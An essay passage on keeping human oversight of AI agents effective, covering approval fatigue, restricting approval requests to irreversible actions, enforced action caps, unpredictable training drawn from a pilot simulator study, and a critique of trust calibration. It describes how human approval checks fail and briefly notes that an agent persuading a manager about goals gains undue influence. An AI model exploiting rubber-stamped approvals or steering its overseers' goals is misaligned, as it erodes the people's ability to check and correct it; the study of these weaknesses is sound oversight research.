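The most serious drawback of frequent approval requests is that people stop reading them. Mitchell and colleagues warned of this, and users of coding agents already approve the great majority of requests. A person who clicks "approve" without reading still feels in control but is no longer checking what the system does.

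The usual way to reduce approval requests is to have the system ask only about actions that nobody can undo. This helps if people review the remaining requests carefully enough to make up for the harmful actions they no longer see. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 200 steps a day, of which 10 are irreversible, and 80% of harmful steps are irreversible. If the agent asks about all 200 steps, the manager skims the requests and catches 40% of the harmful steps. If it asks about only the 10 irreversible steps, the manager reads the requests properly and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them, or 72% of all harmful steps. Asking about every step would catch more only if fewer than about 44% of harmful steps were irreversible.

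Developers would have to sort actions by their consequences as well as by whether the computer can reverse them, which makes the sorting harder. If an agent copies a client's home address into a shared document, anyone can delete the address, but a colleague may already have read it.

People also need to understand what they are approving. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in analyses coded by AI, even after a warning that the AI makes mistakes. If the manager cannot understand the command on the screen, previewing it reassures them without helping them catch errors.

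Even a careful expert cannot approve actions that happen too fast. At two seconds per approval, a person would have needed 50 minutes to confirm the trades that Knight Capital's program made in one second. People can control such a system only by limiting beforehand what it may do and having it stop automatically at the limit. Knight had a limit but nothing to enforce it. If an enforced limit is too low, however, it can block legitimate trades. The manager could similarly cap the agent's daily refunds, which would limit the damage even if they all went out in the first minute.

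### Practising for the unexpected

Some operators cannot stop when automation fails. Pilots, for example, have to keep flying, and those who practise the same emergency repeatedly may learn to handle only that version of it. Unpredictable training is meant to make them diagnose the fault each time, so that they learn the underlying principles as well as the response.

Landman and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the unexpected stall, tested this in 2018. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, practising how to handle a failed engine and a failed rudder. Ten knew which fault was coming and how to respond, and they repeated the same runs. The first time the other ten met each fault, they knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers also mixed the two faults for this group and varied the timing, the wind and the side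 affected. These pilots took longer to identify some of the faults during practice.

In the main test, one engine slowly lost power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight.

The unpredictable group found the faults easier to understand and handled the engines better, but did not identify the faults significantly faster. When one engine is weak, adding power on the other side can roll the aircraft over at low speed. Three pilots in the predictable group made the situation worse by adding power as they were losing control.

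The training apparently taught pilots about uneven engine power rather than how to handle surprises in general. The two groups did about equally well in another test, where the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a fault neither group had practised. All the tests came soon after the practice, so they cannot show how long the benefit lasts. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because each group had only ten pilots.

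Still, unpredictable training has the best direct evidence of improving people's control. The experiment did not measure trust, and it concerned equipment failures. In a similar exercise for the manager, an agent would sometimes offer the wrong refund and sometimes write to the wrong client, and the manager would not be told which mistake to look for. This might help the manager recognise a bad action, but it would not help if the agent had already sent the email.

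### Is trust the wrong target?

Several of these measures would work whether or not people's trust was accurate. For example, a daily cap on refunds protects the business even if a manager trusts the agent too much. This fits Benk and Sokol's argument that researchers have focused too much on calibrating trust.

They divide a decision into three levels: which option to choose, how to choose, and what the goals and options are. Whether to trust an AI is only part of the second level, because delegating to an AI is one strategy among several. A person could also follow a fixed rule, or take a small step and see what happens.

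Benk and Sokol's objection that calibration needs a right answer and settled goals rests on a distinction from decision theory. People know the possible options and outcomes in small-world problems, but not in large-world ones. They argue that researchers often turn large-world problems into small-world ones so they can score trust, and so leave out what made the problems hard.

The *CRiDiT* chatbot has this flaw. Its designers set the starting estimate of how much trust it deserved at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. Users' initial trust averaged 0.66, so the chatbot classified all 15 people as trusting it too little before they had asked it anything. Nobody knows how much a person should trust a chatbot to weigh the evidence in a legal dispute, and the right level can't be determined from a general test score. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their system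 created this apparent undertrust, and recommend basing the estimate on evidence from the task or waiting until there is some.

The students' wish for a preview also supports Benk and Sokol, because better-calibrated trust would not have let them change the email. But the forecasting experiments are evidence against rejecting trust as a target in every case. The school students' test results were known, the model was more accurate than most participants, and people who relied on it earned more, so knowing how good the model was mattered a great deal.

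Trust also matters in choosing among the other strategies. A manager who lets the agent search files without asking permission has judged that it searches well enough, and the right cap on refunds depends partly on how often the agent grants them wrongly. Benk and Sokol do not deny this. They claim only that researchers use calibration for problems it does not suit, and they seem right about that.

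Their alternative is less developed. They want people and AI systems to work out the goals, options and uncertainties together, but they offer no experiment showing that this improves decisions. They also admit that it is hard to judge how well someone made a decision separately from its outcome. For example, few people would call the hiker's choice of path a success after the injury, however carefully the hiker chose.

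An AI that helps set the goals also has more influence than one that only recommends how to reach them. If the agent persuades the manager that keeping the client matters more than the cost of a refund, that view will affect every later decision about the complaint. The manager would still have to judge, without a test score, whether the agent's advice about goals deserved trust.
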